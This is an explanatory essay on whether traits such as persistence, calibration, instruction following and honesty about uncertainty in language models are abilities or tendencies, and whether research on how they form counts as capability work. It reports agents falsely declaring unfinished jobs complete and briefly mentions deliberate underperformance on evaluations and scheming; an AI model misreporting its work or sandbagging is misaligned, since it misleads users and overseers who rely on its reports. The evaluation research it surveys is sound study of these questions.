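# AI traits that are both dispositions and capabilities, and whether studying how they form is capability work

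## Which traits are in question, and why does their classification matter?

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, differ in what they know and can work out. They also differ in how they tend to behave, including how closely they keep to a request, how sure they sound, and how soon they give up. Some of these tendencies affect how well a model performs, and AI researchers have no settled practice for classifying them as habits or abilities. How they are classified affects whether research into how training produces them counts as research on making AI more powerful.

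Suppose a company gives the same job to two coding agents, which are language models that can run commands, edit files and read the results. The job is to move a payroll program onto a new database, which takes several hundred steps. Both agents are equally skilled with the programming language and the databases. Around the fortieth step, a test fails because the new machine lacks a software package that the old one had. One agent writes up its progress and stops. The other reads the error message, installs the package, runs the test again and works through a dozen more failures until the program works. Any benchmark that counts finished jobs will rank the second agent as more capable.

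It is harder to say whether the difference is one of ability or habit. A natural check is to take the agent that stopped and tell it to continue. If it then finishes, it could already do the work and merely tended to stop. If it tries the same useless fix twenty times, it lacked something besides persistence.

Early stopping of this sort is common in current agents. *SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) gave five models 1,050 tasks in simulated businesses and allowed somewhat more tool calls than a reference solution needed. On the longest tasks, 54% of the failed final answers came from runs that had met less than a quarter of the task's goals and still had more than half of their tool calls left, compared with 2.4% on the shortest tasks. *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on handling cases for patients, recorded 1,053 incomplete runs. In 744 of them (71%), the agent declared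 itself finished with required work still open, and only 219 runs hit the limit on actions.

Neither result shows that the agents could have done the rest. For runs that had met a failure, Liu and colleagues compared the share of goals met within the reference number of tool calls with the share met once extra calls were allowed. The extra calls raised the share from 61.0% to 88.6% on the shortest tasks, but only from 51.2% to 56.9% on the longest. The small gain on the longest tasks is equally consistent with agents that cannot do the remaining work and agents that leave the extra calls unused. *BABA-Bench* traces most of its unfinished cases to agents that did not find the route, which looks more like a lack of ability.

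### How a model is made

Much of the difficulty arises because developers build these systems in stages that affect knowledge and conduct together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes these stages. In pre-training, the developer runs enormous quantities of text through the model, which predicts what comes next at each point. An algorithm compares each prediction with the real text and slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model. A base model has learned a lot of grammar and facts, and some ability to reason, but it only continues text. Given the question "How do I reset my router?", it may well produce five more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet.

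Everything after that is post-training. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers show the model examples of requests with good responses, and the model learns to produce similar responses. Reinforcement learning follows, in which the training process scores the model's own outputs and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score reflects which answers people prefer. Clear answers that do what the user asked score well, but answers that merely please can too.

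Developers also apply reinforcement learning to tasks that a computer can score, chiefly in mathematics and programming, for example by testing whether a program does what it should. If going back over a failed step leads to more passes, the training strengthens that habit. Developers don't have to write "keep trying" or "check your work" into the training for this to happen.

In practice the stages overlap, and developers alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specifications. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that, since January 2025, capability gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more data. Post-training, which shapes a model's conduct, is therefore also a main source of new capability, so developers can hardly work on one without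 affecting the other.

### The terms

A capability is what a model can do when it tries, and evaluators can measure it by how success falls as tasks get harder. A disposition is what a model tends to do when it could do otherwise. Many papers call this a "propensity". For example, *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts what a system can do with what it tends to do.

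However, Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) complain in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* that people use "capability", "propensity", "skill" and "ability" interchangeably. They also follow a philosophical tradition that counts capabilities as dispositions, since a capability is also a matter of what a system would do under given conditions, just as a glass is fragile because it would break if struck. On their account, capabilities vary with the demands of a task and propensities vary with its incentives, which is one of several formal tests for telling the two apart. The dispute over capability research depends on the narrower sense of "disposition", a tendency as opposed to an ability.

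Elicitation means getting a model to show an ability it already has, by prompting or light training. Telling the stalled coding agent to carry on is a simple example. Success shows that the model had the ability, but failure is only weak evidence that it didn't, because a better prompt might have worked. The concept matters because a model that gains a new ability and one that starts using an old ability can get the same benchmark scores.

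Capability work is research whose main or foreseeable effect is to make AI systems able to do more. Designing a more efficient training algorithm is plainly capability work. Because the definition includes foreseeable effects, it can also cover research with a different aim. For example, a team studying why models bluff might discover how to make them finish more jobs. If the team could have foreseen that result, its research would also be capability work.

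### Four mixed traits

Instruction following is doing what was asked, within the limits stated. Suppose a tenant asks a model for a summary of a lease in under a hundred words, without legal terms, and gets three accurate paragraphs full of legal terms. The model understood the lease well enough, but the tenant still has no usable summary. Instruction following also affects tests of other abilities. Voudouris and colleagues list it among the incidental demands that change benchmark scores without reflecting the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure.

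Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and actual accuracy. If a calibrated model answers a hundred questions about train connections and says it is 70% sure of each answer, about seventy of the answers will be right. A model that gave the same answers but claimed to be certain of them all would know just as much about trains, but a traveller using it would have no reason to check any connection before leaving.

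Honesty about uncertainty means telling the user when the model does not know, is unsure or has not finished. In *BABA-Bench*, 233 of the 717 closing summaries that clearly claimed the case was complete (32%) came from runs that had not reached all the required outcomes. The figure is approximate because the first two reviewers agreed only moderately on how to label the summaries, and others had to settle the disagreements. A patient who believed such a summary would stop chasing a matter that was still open. Calibration does not guarantee this honesty, because a model may give well-judged percentages when asked and still report an unfinished job as complete.

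The tendency to answer beyond one's knowledge can affect a model's scores as well as trust in it. Romero and colleagues describe an experiment that tried to predict whether models would answer particular questions correctly, at first using only the abilities each question demanded. Adding a measure of this tendency made a difference on reading tests in which the passage didn't answer half of the questions. A model that always answers will fail those questions however well it reads.

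Persistence is continuing to work on a task through errors and obstacles instead of stopping early. An assistant asked to find a plumber for Saturday persists too little if it reports failure after two refusals, and too much if it spends the afternoon writing to the same two plumbers. Training can produce either fault. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compares agents trained at different horizons and describes under-persistence at the shortest, productive persistence in the middle, and over-persistence at the longest. On one text-editor task, an agent trained at a shorter horizon succeeded in five of eight attempts, while the agent trained at the longest succeeded in three of eight, with far longer runs. Eight attempts is a small sample, but the failed runs on another task also suggest over-persistence. In those runs, the agent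 often had a working script, noticed a trivial formatting flaw, and broke the script while trying to fix it.

### Two cases for comparison

Unlike these four, some traits are easy for almost anyone to classify. A preference for a colour, for example, is close to a pure disposition. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly models prefer red or blue, and they illustrate the idea with a choice between two pots of money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200 instead, a much stronger preference for red does no harm. The arithmetic is trivial in both cases, so a model that picks the poorer pot does not lack the ability to compare two numbers.

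Multiplying long numbers without a calculator is close to a pure capability. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave several small models bare multiplication problems and no tools. Gemma 4 E2B, a small model from Google, got 40% of the products right when both numbers had two digits, 2.6% when both had three, and 0.8% when one had three and the other four. The definition of a capability would lead us to expect this decline with length, and no change of attitude would improve the model's accuracy. Larger models of an earlier generation showed the same pattern. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Patil, Kumar and colleagues (2026) cite a finding that GPT-4, a leading model in 2023, dropped from 59% on three-digit multiplication to 4% on four-digit. Commercial models have since improved at arithmetic, as Bolton and colleagues note, and often use a tool for large calculations.

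Neither example is purely a capability or purely a disposition. Performance in arithmetic depends partly on the tendency to use a calculator when one is available, and the colour preference, though clearly a disposition, costs the model money. Affecting performance therefore cannot be enough to make a trait a capability, or every bias would be one. The four mixed traits seem to stand out because their effects are broader. A preference for red hurts performance only on the few tasks that involve colour, while a habit of giving up at the first error hurts it on nearly every long task.

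### What depends on the label

Many AI safety researchers try not to speed up the technology whose risks worry them. AI Safety Book's *Safety and General Capabilities*, a page of teaching material, recommends "differential technological development", which means advancing safety features while slowing more dangerous developments, because AI research often affects both safety and general capabilities. For instance, stronger language models are better at avoiding harmful answers but may also be better at deceiving people. A researcher who follows this advice has to decide whether a project counts as safety or capability work before starting it, and again before publishing the results.

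That decision is awkward for research on how traits form. *Developmental Cognitive Interpretability*, for example, aims to model how the cognition behind a model's behaviour changes during training, well enough to predict the behaviour that an untested training process would produce. Someone worried about scheming, where an AI secretly pursues its own goals, could use such predictions to rule out a dangerous process in advance. A company that wanted agents to work through the night without giving up could use the same method to choose a process that produces them.

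If safety researchers class all research on how these traits form as capability work and avoid it, fewer independent people will study why agents report unfinished jobs as complete. That would be odd when, as Romero and colleagues point out, the European Union's code of practice for AI suggests taking propensities into account. If safety researchers instead class it all as safety work, they may publish methods for building stronger agents while believing they are only describing character.

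The label would also matter in a slowdown, because any rule limiting the pace of capabilities work would have to define what counts as advancing capabilities. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks the US government to support an international effort to build the means to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories fear that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on "pacing the rate of capabilities advancement" so that work on preventing risks can keep up.

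*Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) distinguishes building more powerful AI, which could stop, from using or studying existing models, which could continue. Research on how traits form does not fit neatly into either category. To learn what makes an agent persistent, experimenters often have to train and compare several versions of a model, and one of them may be better than any model they had before.

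There are three possible answers to whether research into how these traits form counts as capability work. One is that it always does, because persistence and the other mixed traits affect which tasks a model completes. On this view, anyone who learns how training produces these traits has learned how to produce more capable systems, whatever the purpose of the research.

The opposite view is that studying how these traits form never counts as capability work. On this view, the research concerns what models tend to do with abilities they already have, so a model that stops bluffing or starts finishing its work has gained no new ability, however much its scores improve.

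Whether studying how a trait forms is capability work depends on the trait and on the finding. If a study shows that a certain way of scoring answers leads agents to claim success falsely, a developer could use it to remove the false claims without the agents completing any more tasks. But if a study identifies the training examples from which agents learn to recover from errors, a developer who copies those examples may get agents that complete many more tasks, and may well have wanted the study for that reason.

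## How can a disposition be told apart from a capability?

Telling a stalled agent to carry on is a reasonable check for one agent on one job, but classifying a trait takes a more general rule. Researchers have proposed several, and four are precise enough to apply to instruction following, calibration, honesty about uncertainty and persistence. They are based on how behaviour responds to incentives, whether a model can have too much of a trait, whether the model would succeed if it tried, and how its work on a whole job compares with its work on the parts.

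A benchmark score alone is not enough to tell a disposition from a capability. Voudouris and colleagues compare such scores to judging the heat of a cup of tea with eight makeshift indicators, including a piece of chocolate and two people's hands. If five of the eight react, the tea scores 62.5%. Hotter tea would usually score higher, but the score would not give its temperature, and a different set of indicators would produce a different score. Similarly, a model that scores 62.5% in mathematics may have failed the other problems because they had too many steps, or because it gave up on them.

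### Demands and incentives

Voudouris and colleagues instead propose holding the system fixed, changing one feature of the situation at a time, and recording how often the behaviour occurs. They write the probability of a behaviour v as p(v | π, θ), where π is the features of the situation and θ is the properties of the system. Varying the demands, which are the features that make the behaviour harder to carry out, measures a capability. Varying the incentives, which are the features that make the system more or less inclined towards the behaviour, measures a propensity.

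For arithmetic, the demands might be the number of steps, the length of the numbers and the amount of carrying. Evaluators have to choose these before they see any results. If they call a problem hard because models failed it, they cannot then explain the failures by its difficulty.

Their example of a propensity is honesty under pressure. The evaluator varies how well the user justifies a request morally, how urgent or vulnerable the user seems, and whether there are signs that someone is monitoring the conversation. None of this makes an answer harder to write. Oddly, the evaluator then records whether the model gives procedural advice that it isn't allowed to give. That is closer to resisting improper requests than to honesty, and it has little to do with admitting that a job is unfinished. The example is a thought experiment, with no results from any model.

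The same design would work for honesty about uncertainty. An experimenter could give an agent a nine-step job in which two steps fail, and vary whether the user has mentioned needing good news before a meeting. If the agent reports the failures only when the user hasn't mentioned this, an incentive has changed its behaviour. The experimenter could then vary how easy the failures are to notice, from an error message in plain view to one line in a 4,000-line log. If the agent's reports get worse as the failures get harder to notice, the trait also depends on a capability.

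Demand and incentive can each affect the other three traits too. A model may follow fewer instructions as their number grows (demand), or drop a word limit when the user seems to enjoy long answers (incentive). Its stated confidence may drift from its accuracy on obscure subjects, or rise when the user clearly wants a firm answer. An agent may stop because the obstacles are difficult or because the prompt gave it little reason to continue.

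By this test, all four traits could be both dispositions and capabilities. Voudouris and colleagues treat demands and incentives as independent of each other, so a single behaviour can depend on both, and a careful experiment would estimate how much each contributes. They also allow for features that may belong to neither group, such as the available time or tools.

Someone has to sort the features first, which is difficult. A longer task is harder, but it may also make stopping more attractive to a model whose training favoured short answers. If success falls with length, either the difficulty or the inclination to stop could explain it. Voudouris and colleagues admit that no mature theory yet identifies the features that matter for AI systems.

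### Whether a model can have too much of the trait

A test that requires less sorting looks at how the chance of success changes as a trait gets stronger. According to Romero-Alvarado and colleagues, more of a capability never makes success less likely, while a propensity can be too weak or too strong. In one of their examples, a model chooses between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. On average these are worth $10, $15 and $5, so the middle option is best. A reckless model takes the 1% chance and a timid one takes the certain $10, so success requires risk aversion within an ideal range.

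For capabilities, they use a curve that designers of human ability tests have relied on for decades:

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a sets how steeply the curve rises. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is one half. As ability increases further, the chance keeps rising towards 1.

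For propensities, they multiply a rising curve by a falling one:

P(success) = A × σ(a′(θ − l)) × σ(a′(u − θ))

Now θ is the strength of the tendency, and l and u are the lower and upper limits of the band. The first σ term is small when the tendency is too weak, and the second is small when it is too strong. a′ and A correct for half the width of the band, r = (u − l)/2. The adjusted slope a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1 makes the sides steeper for narrow bands, and the factor A = 1/σ(a′r)² raises the peak to exactly 1. Without these corrections, the formula would predict frequent failure even for a model at the centre of a narrow band. That would be wrong for the nearly equal red and blue pots of money, where a model with no colour preference should always succeed.

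Take a band from −2 to 1 and a slope of 1. Half the width is 1.5, so a′ is about 1.95 and A about 1.11. At a trait level of 2, the rising term is almost 1 and the falling term is σ(−1.95), or about 0.125. Multiplying by 1.11 gives a success rate of about 0.14. An ordinary capability curve with a difficulty of −2 behaves quite differently:

| Trait level | Two-sided curve, band −2 to 1 | Capability curve, difficulty −2 |
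|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (middle of the band) | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| 1 (upper limit) | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| 2 (beyond the band) | 0.14 | 0.98 |

The capability curve is the limit of the two-sided curve as the upper limit u grows without bound. The band widens, so 1/r approaches 0, e^(1/r) approaches 1, and a′ approaches a. A approaches 1, and so does the falling term, because u − θ keeps growing. This leaves σ(a(θ − l)), the ordinary curve with the lower limit as its difficulty. In the example, moving the upper limit from 1 to 100 raises the probability of success at trait level 2 from 0.14 to 0.98.

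A capability is therefore a trait that an agent cannot have too much of, at least on the tasks in question. If extra attempts carry no penalty and a computer checks only the final result, an agent can hardly persist too much, so persistence will look like a capability. But an agent can persist too much if it can damage finished work, as some agents trained at long horizons did when they broke working scripts over trivial flaws. The mathematics doesn't determine which traits can be excessive, so experimenters have to find out on tasks where excess can do harm.

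It seems a model can be too honest about uncertainty, since one that attaches doubts to every answer is of little use. Voudouris and colleagues also say that too much honesty can be unsafe on some tasks. A model can also follow instructions too closely. If told to keep a lease summary under a hundred words, it might leave out the notice period, which the tenant most needed to know.

Calibration is harder to classify because stated confidence can be too high or too low, but it cannot match accuracy too closely. The framework that Romero-Alvarado and colleagues use makes the same distinction. It lists recognising the limits of one's knowledge among 18 kinds of ability a question may demand, but treats the tendency to answer beyond one's knowledge as a propensity. On this account, knowing where one's knowledge ends is separate from acting on it, and a calibrated model must do both.

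To measure propensities, the researchers wrote 1,412 multiple-choice questions that were easy enough for ability to matter little. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 estimated the band for each question on a scale from −3 to 3. In one question, a journalist asks an economist how an experimental medical technology will affect financial markets, and the right choice is to admit a lack of expertise. The researchers ran twelve models without a prompt and with prompts at seven levels, from complete bias in one direction to complete bias in the other. They then calculated the trait level that best fit the pattern of right and wrong answers.

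The models' measured tendency to answer beyond their knowledge closely followed the level set in the prompt. The correlation was at least 0.89 in eleven of the twelve models, and the exception came from one failed estimate. However, the models shifted less than they were prompted to, with GPT-4o ranging from −1.77 to 1.34. One would expect a disposition to be this easy to steer, whereas no prompt of that kind would teach a small model to multiply four-digit numbers. But the method relies on instruction following. Llama 3.2, a small model from Meta, stayed slightly below zero even under the strongest prompt to pronounce on everything, and the researchers could not tell whether it was resisting the prompt or was unable to follow it.

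They also tested whether propensities help predict success. For each model, they trained a statistical forecaster on labels describing what each question demands, and scored its forecasts by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that the forecaster gave a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen question it got wrong. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

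The researchers used six existing benchmarks, including questions from the American SAT and LSAT admissions tests, and a different set of twelve models. Adding labels for three propensities (answering beyond one's knowledge, risk aversion and introversion) raised the forecaster's AUROC by an average of 0.019 on benchmarks it had not trained on. The gain appeared for ten of the twelve models, and a result this consistent would occur by chance about seven times in a thousand if the labels were useless (p = 0.0068). On new questions from familiar benchmarks, the gain was only 0.0015, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.38).

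An improvement of 0.019 means that the forecaster puts about two more pairs in every hundred in the right order. This is modest evidence that propensities matter separately from ability, and it is weaker still because the labels describe the questions, not the models, so they may partly capture difficulty that the ability labels missed. The evidence for using a band with two limits is stronger. On the reading tests with unanswerable questions, replacing each band with its midpoint made the forecasts worse in all six comparisons, significantly so in five. A midpoint of zero can mean either that any level of the trait will do or that only a neutral level will.

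In October 2026, Romero and colleagues extended the approach to 28 propensities, with 8,376 questions. One model wrote the questions with an intended band for each, and another estimated the bands without seeing the intended ones. The two bands matched exactly on 30.5% of the questions and were within one level of each other at both ends on 83.2%, though the second standard is not very demanding on a scale with only seven levels. The battery also doesn't include estimates of where any actual model falls on the scale.

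This battery covers only one of the traits at issue here, the tendency to answer beyond one's knowledge, which bears on honesty about uncertainty. It has no entry for instruction following, calibration or persistence. The nearest entries are conformity and conscientiousness, which have the fewest questions, 48 and 72. Romero and colleagues invite others to propose further propensities but warn that these "may end up being a capability instead". José Hernández-Orallo, who researches AI evaluation in Valencia and Cambridge, is an author of this battery, the two-sided model, and the account based on demands and incentives, so the three are not independent.

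### What counts as trying

Many philosophers have held that a person who would succeed at something if they tried is able to do it. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt this idea to AI. They imagine a man who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. He may get one wrong in bad light without losing the ability. Likewise, a model that fails under one prompt may succeed under another. On their definition, a model can do X if, under some conditions, such as a suitable prompt, it reliably succeeds at X whenever its output is best explained as directed at X.

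To apply this definition, an evaluator must be able to tell from a model's behaviour whether it attempted the task. Harding and Sharadin suggest changing the input and checking how the output responds. Suppose a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34. If it is attempting addition, its answer should change when the question becomes 24 + 34 but stay the same when the original question is reworded as "the sum of 23 and 34". A model instructed to print 57 whatever the question would still print 57 for 24 + 34, so its correct answer to the original question was not an attempt at addition. The evaluator discards such outputs and measures how often the rest are correct, treating the result with more caution when fewer remain.

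When training makes a model follow more instructions, it helps to ask whether the model attempts more of them or succeeds at more of those it attempts. Harding and Sharadin argue that RLHF mostly changes what models attempt. A model that has learned to refuse to write hate speech can usually still write it, as light retraining or a clever prompt will show. By contrast, asking a model to reason step by step makes it more likely to succeed at tasks it attempts.

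For the tenant's summary, the evaluator can raise the limit from a hundred words to two hundred. If the summary gets longer but still exceeds the limit, the model is trying to meet it but lacks the skill. If the length doesn't change, the model is ignoring the limit. To test honesty about uncertainty, the evaluator can leave different steps of a job undone and see whether the closing summary changes to match.

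Calibration is harder to test this way. A model's stated confidence should fall as an evaluator moves from easy questions to obscure ones. A model that claims 90% confidence every time seems not to be trying, like the one that always prints 57. But a model that was trying might also claim 90% every time if it couldn't tell its strong subjects from its weak ones. Discarding those answers as non-attempts would leave nothing to measure. When attempts are this scarce, Harding and Sharadin suggest using evidence from inside the model.

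Persistence raises a deeper problem because it is part of trying. The log of the coding agent that stopped at the fortieth step of the payroll job supports opposite conclusions, depending on what counts as trying. If trying includes keeping at the job, the agent did not really try, so the evaluator discards the run and the agent's record of ability is unchanged. If a serious start is enough, the run was a failed attempt and counts against the agent. Changing the input doesn't help much either. With a different database the agent would have taken different steps, which shows that the first forty were directed at the job but not whether stopping there ended the attempt.

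The problem is worse when the ability is persistence. An agent that tries to keep going is already keeping going, so nearly any agent would persist if it tried. An agent would then count as able to persist under the definition even if no prompt could get it to continue past its first error.

Harding and Sharadin discuss a similar case, in which RLHF works so well that a model would never attempt hate speech under any prompt. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, although most people would say that training had removed the ability. They mention a fix from the philosophical literature, which is to look for some other action that is practically available to the agent and would normally lead to the result. For a language model, an available action is roughly one that it is likely to produce.

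Applying the repair to the stalled agent means looking for something it is likely to do that would let it finish the job. For example, it might list the remaining steps and return to the list after each error. If that usually works, the agent had the ability and stopped out of habit. If nothing it is likely to do works, its lack of persistence amounts to a lack of ability.

The answer can also depend on how the agent is deployed. Harding and Sharadin distinguish a general ability from the ability to do something in a particular deployment. The agent can move the payroll program when a user is there to type "continue", but not when it runs alone overnight. For the company that runs it overnight, training the agent to persist would add a new ability, even if the agent already had every skill involved.

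### Comparing a whole job with its parts

Measuring a model's skills separately is one way to avoid the argument about trying. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) defines goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities towards a given goal. The paper estimates what the model could achieve by using its skills fully, and compares that with what it does achieve.

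Their experiments take place in a simulated world of blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. A model can measure a block as often as it likes, but each reading contains random error, so an accurate estimate takes several. In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The researchers first give it the smaller task of estimating a single block's height, and record its errors. They then simulate a builder that makes the same errors but always stacks the two blocks it believes are tallest. Goal-directedness is

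GD = (actual result − random result) / (predicted result − random result)

Two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15 cm on average. Suppose the simulation predicts 17 cm from the model's measuring skill, and the model's real towers average 16.5 cm. The model gains 1.5 cm over random picking, out of a predicted 2 cm, so its score is 1.5/2, or 0.75. A score of 1 means the model fully uses the measured skills, so a model that measures badly can still score 1 if its towers are as good as its measurements allow.

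Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, and most fell short of full goal-directedness. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only a step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for instance, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more readings, and built an inferior tower anyway. GPT-4o could build a specified arrangement almost perfectly when that was the whole task, but it did no better than other models when it also had to work out the arrangement. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness.

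Another task tests persistence more directly by having the model build a tower of 15 blocks that collapses partway through. The model can then rebuild it or give up. Apart from the Gemini models, the models ranked in the same order on this task as on goal-directedness. This suggests that rebuilding after a setback and measuring carefully may reflect the same tendency, though eight models is a small sample.

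The researchers also used prompts to try to change the tendency in Gemini 2.0 Flash. Urging it to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. This fits the account based on demands and incentives, which holds that a propensity would respond to incentives in this way. But even with encouragement, the model performed well below what its measuring skill allowed, which illustrates why failing to elicit an ability is weak evidence that a model lacks it.

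A low score suggests unwillingness only if the model understands how the parts of the task fit together. Otherwise, it may have planned badly. Everitt and colleagues read the logs and found that models nearly always had the right approach, although in three of the four main tasks they needed a hint that their first idea might not be the best. The researchers also ruled out text length as the cause of the decline in measuring. The score covers only the goal in the prompt, but a model may have competing goals from its training, such as keeping answers short.

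A model might also deliberately do badly on the separate skills. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), which looks at models' internal representations as well as their behaviour, mentions this risk. Such underperformance would lower the predicted result and make the model look more goal-directed than it is. The 2025 experiments also left out reasoning models, which are trained to work through problems at length before answering, because these models often invented the simulator's replies. The results therefore show that models can fail to use skills they have, but they are a poor guide to how often current agents do so.

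The same comparison could be made for the other traits. An evaluator can test whether a model follows five instructions one at a time and then all together, although a worse result on the combined set might mean that the instructions interfere with one another. For calibration, the evaluator can ask how confident the model is on single questions and then on the same questions in the middle of a long task. For honesty about uncertainty, the evaluator can ask an agent directly which steps are still open and compare the reply with its closing summary. If the summary called the job complete but the agent lists three open steps when asked, it had the information it needed to report them.

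Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of goal-directedness could increase the risks from goal-directed systems if developers trained models directly on it. They published it because they judged that the benefit of understanding those risks clearly was greater than this danger, and because developers already have many reasons to make models more goal-directed.

### The four traits compared

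None of these works applies all four tests to any single trait. The block experiments are relevant to persistence, and the graded prompts to honesty about uncertainty, but most of the entries below are inferences from the definitions. Calibration is the strongest candidate for a capability, because closer agreement between confidence and accuracy is never a fault. The classification of persistence depends most on the choice of test and task.

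| Trait | Do demands or incentives change it? | Can a model have too much? | Would it succeed if it tried? | Does the whole fall short of the parts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Both: the number of instructions, and hints that the user wants something else | Yes, when obeying the letter defeats the purpose | A skill is missing if the output responds to a limit but misses it; if the output ignores the limit, the model isn't trying | A disposition if it keeps each instruction alone but drops some together, unless they interfere |
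| Calibration | Both: obscure subjects, and users who want a firm answer | No for the agreement with accuracy; yes for confidence itself | Unclear if stated confidence never varies | A disposition if confidence is accurate on single questions but not within a long task |
| Honesty about uncertainty | Both: how hard a failure is to notice, and pressure for good news | Yes, when doubts accompany every answer | Probably, if the model can identify what is unfinished | A disposition if it lists open steps when asked but omits them from its summary |
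| Persistence | Both: the difficulty of obstacles, and whether the result seems to matter | Yes where extra work can do damage; otherwise perhaps not | Depends on whether stopping early counts as trying | A disposition if it has the separate skills and understands the plan but stops |

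## Why does learning to follow instructions raise task performance?

Instruction following depends on both demands and incentives because it has several parts. Suppose the tenant who wanted a plain summary of a lease in under a hundred words also wants it in Polish, with the rent in the first sentence. The model has to understand the request, and it has to be inclined to write the summary rather than continue the tenant's message or offer general advice about leases. It also has to meet all four constraints at once.

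Understanding a request is a capability, because success falls as requests get harder to interpret, while the inclination to comply is a disposition. Meeting several constraints at once is mostly a capability, because success falls as constraints are added, although a model may also ignore a constraint it could have met. Tuning can raise scores by improving any of the three. The large early gains seem to have come mainly from making models more inclined to comply, which let them use abilities they already had. The tests that more recent models still fail mostly measure how well they meet constraints.

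### InstructGPT and the alignment tax

GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model in the early 2020s, had 175 billion parameters (weights) but often failed to do what people asked. When a user asked in French for a story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it produced three more requests for stories. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) tried to fix this in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. About 40 contractors wrote example answers to roughly 13,000 prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on these answers. The contractors then ranked different outputs for the same prompt. The researchers trained a second model to predict these rankings and used its scores as the reward for reinforcement learning. They called the result InstructGPT.

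Raters preferred the full-sized InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger. A model that small can hardly have contained more knowledge than GPT-3, so its advantage probably came from using the knowledge it had to do what people asked. Tuning the largest InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3, which also suggests that the improvement didn't come mainly from new knowledge.

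The researchers also tested how much a prompt could achieve. Two of them each spent an hour looking for the best text to put before a request so that GPT-3 would treat it as an instruction. Raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 alone 85% of the time, and to GPT-3 with the best text 71% of the time, so elicitation alone could produce some of the gain. But the raters were judging usefulness, and more than half of the customers' prompts called for open-ended writing or brainstorming, where a pleasant style may count for as much as ability.

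The training also lowered scores on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Researchers use the term "alignment tax" for performance lost by making a model safer or better behaved. Ouyang and colleagues reduced this loss by mixing ordinary text prediction into the reinforcement learning, but the tuned model still scored lower than GPT-3 on two reading tests and on translation.

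A month later, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic found that the loss in performance depended on model size. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, they reported that RLHF made small models worse on a wide range of tests. Their larger models, with 13 and 52 billion parameters, did better than before on questions without examples, and equally well when solved examples were included. This contrast suggests that tuning mostly showed the larger models what kind of answer to give, as the examples did.

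Bai and colleagues also applied RLHF to models they had already fine-tuned on code. The feedback concerned ordinary conversation, yet the models' programming scores rose. The researchers presume the models had become better at following instructions in general.

### How little training is enough

If tuning mainly shows a model what kind of answer to give, it should not take much data. *LIMA* (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pre-training, and that later training teaches it which formats to use with people. The paper reports strong results from fine-tuning on only 1,000 varied prompts with answers in a consistent style. Such results from so little data would be surprising if tuning had to teach each kind of task.

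*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) went further and did not change the model's weights at all. Its method, URIAL, puts general guidance and as few as three example exchanges before the user's request. Strong base models such as Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B performed better with this prompt than versions of the same models trained with fine-tuning or RLHF. The same team also compared models' word choices before and after tuning. *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025) summarises the result: most of the changes affected stylistic words, such as transitions, while the factual content came from the untuned model.

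In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) deleted the instructions from the LIMA data and trained models on the answers alone. Another language model then compared the models' replies with those of a normally tuned model. A win rate of 50% would mean equal quality. Llama-2-7B won 43.3% of these comparisons after training on answers alone, and 2.4% without this training.

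The explanation seems to be that the base model could already match answers to requests. Hewitt and colleagues tested whether

p(right answer | instruction) > p(answer to another instruction | instruction)

This held for 80.4% of pairs in the base model and 77.4% after normal tuning. The base model failed to answer because it gave even higher probability to text that wasn't an answer, such as another request.

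Even some unsuitable training helped. After training only on poems, Llama-2-7B won 22.9% of comparisons and could write ordinary recipes and biographies on request. Training on chess games made no difference (2.1%). The researchers also wrote three rules by hand, which gradually raised the chance of ending the reply, penalised repetition, and adjusted the probabilities of 15 words or symbols. With these rules, the base model won 24.4% of comparisons. The rules contain no information about any task, so the model could already do whatever it did well with them. It was still far from matching ordinary tuning.

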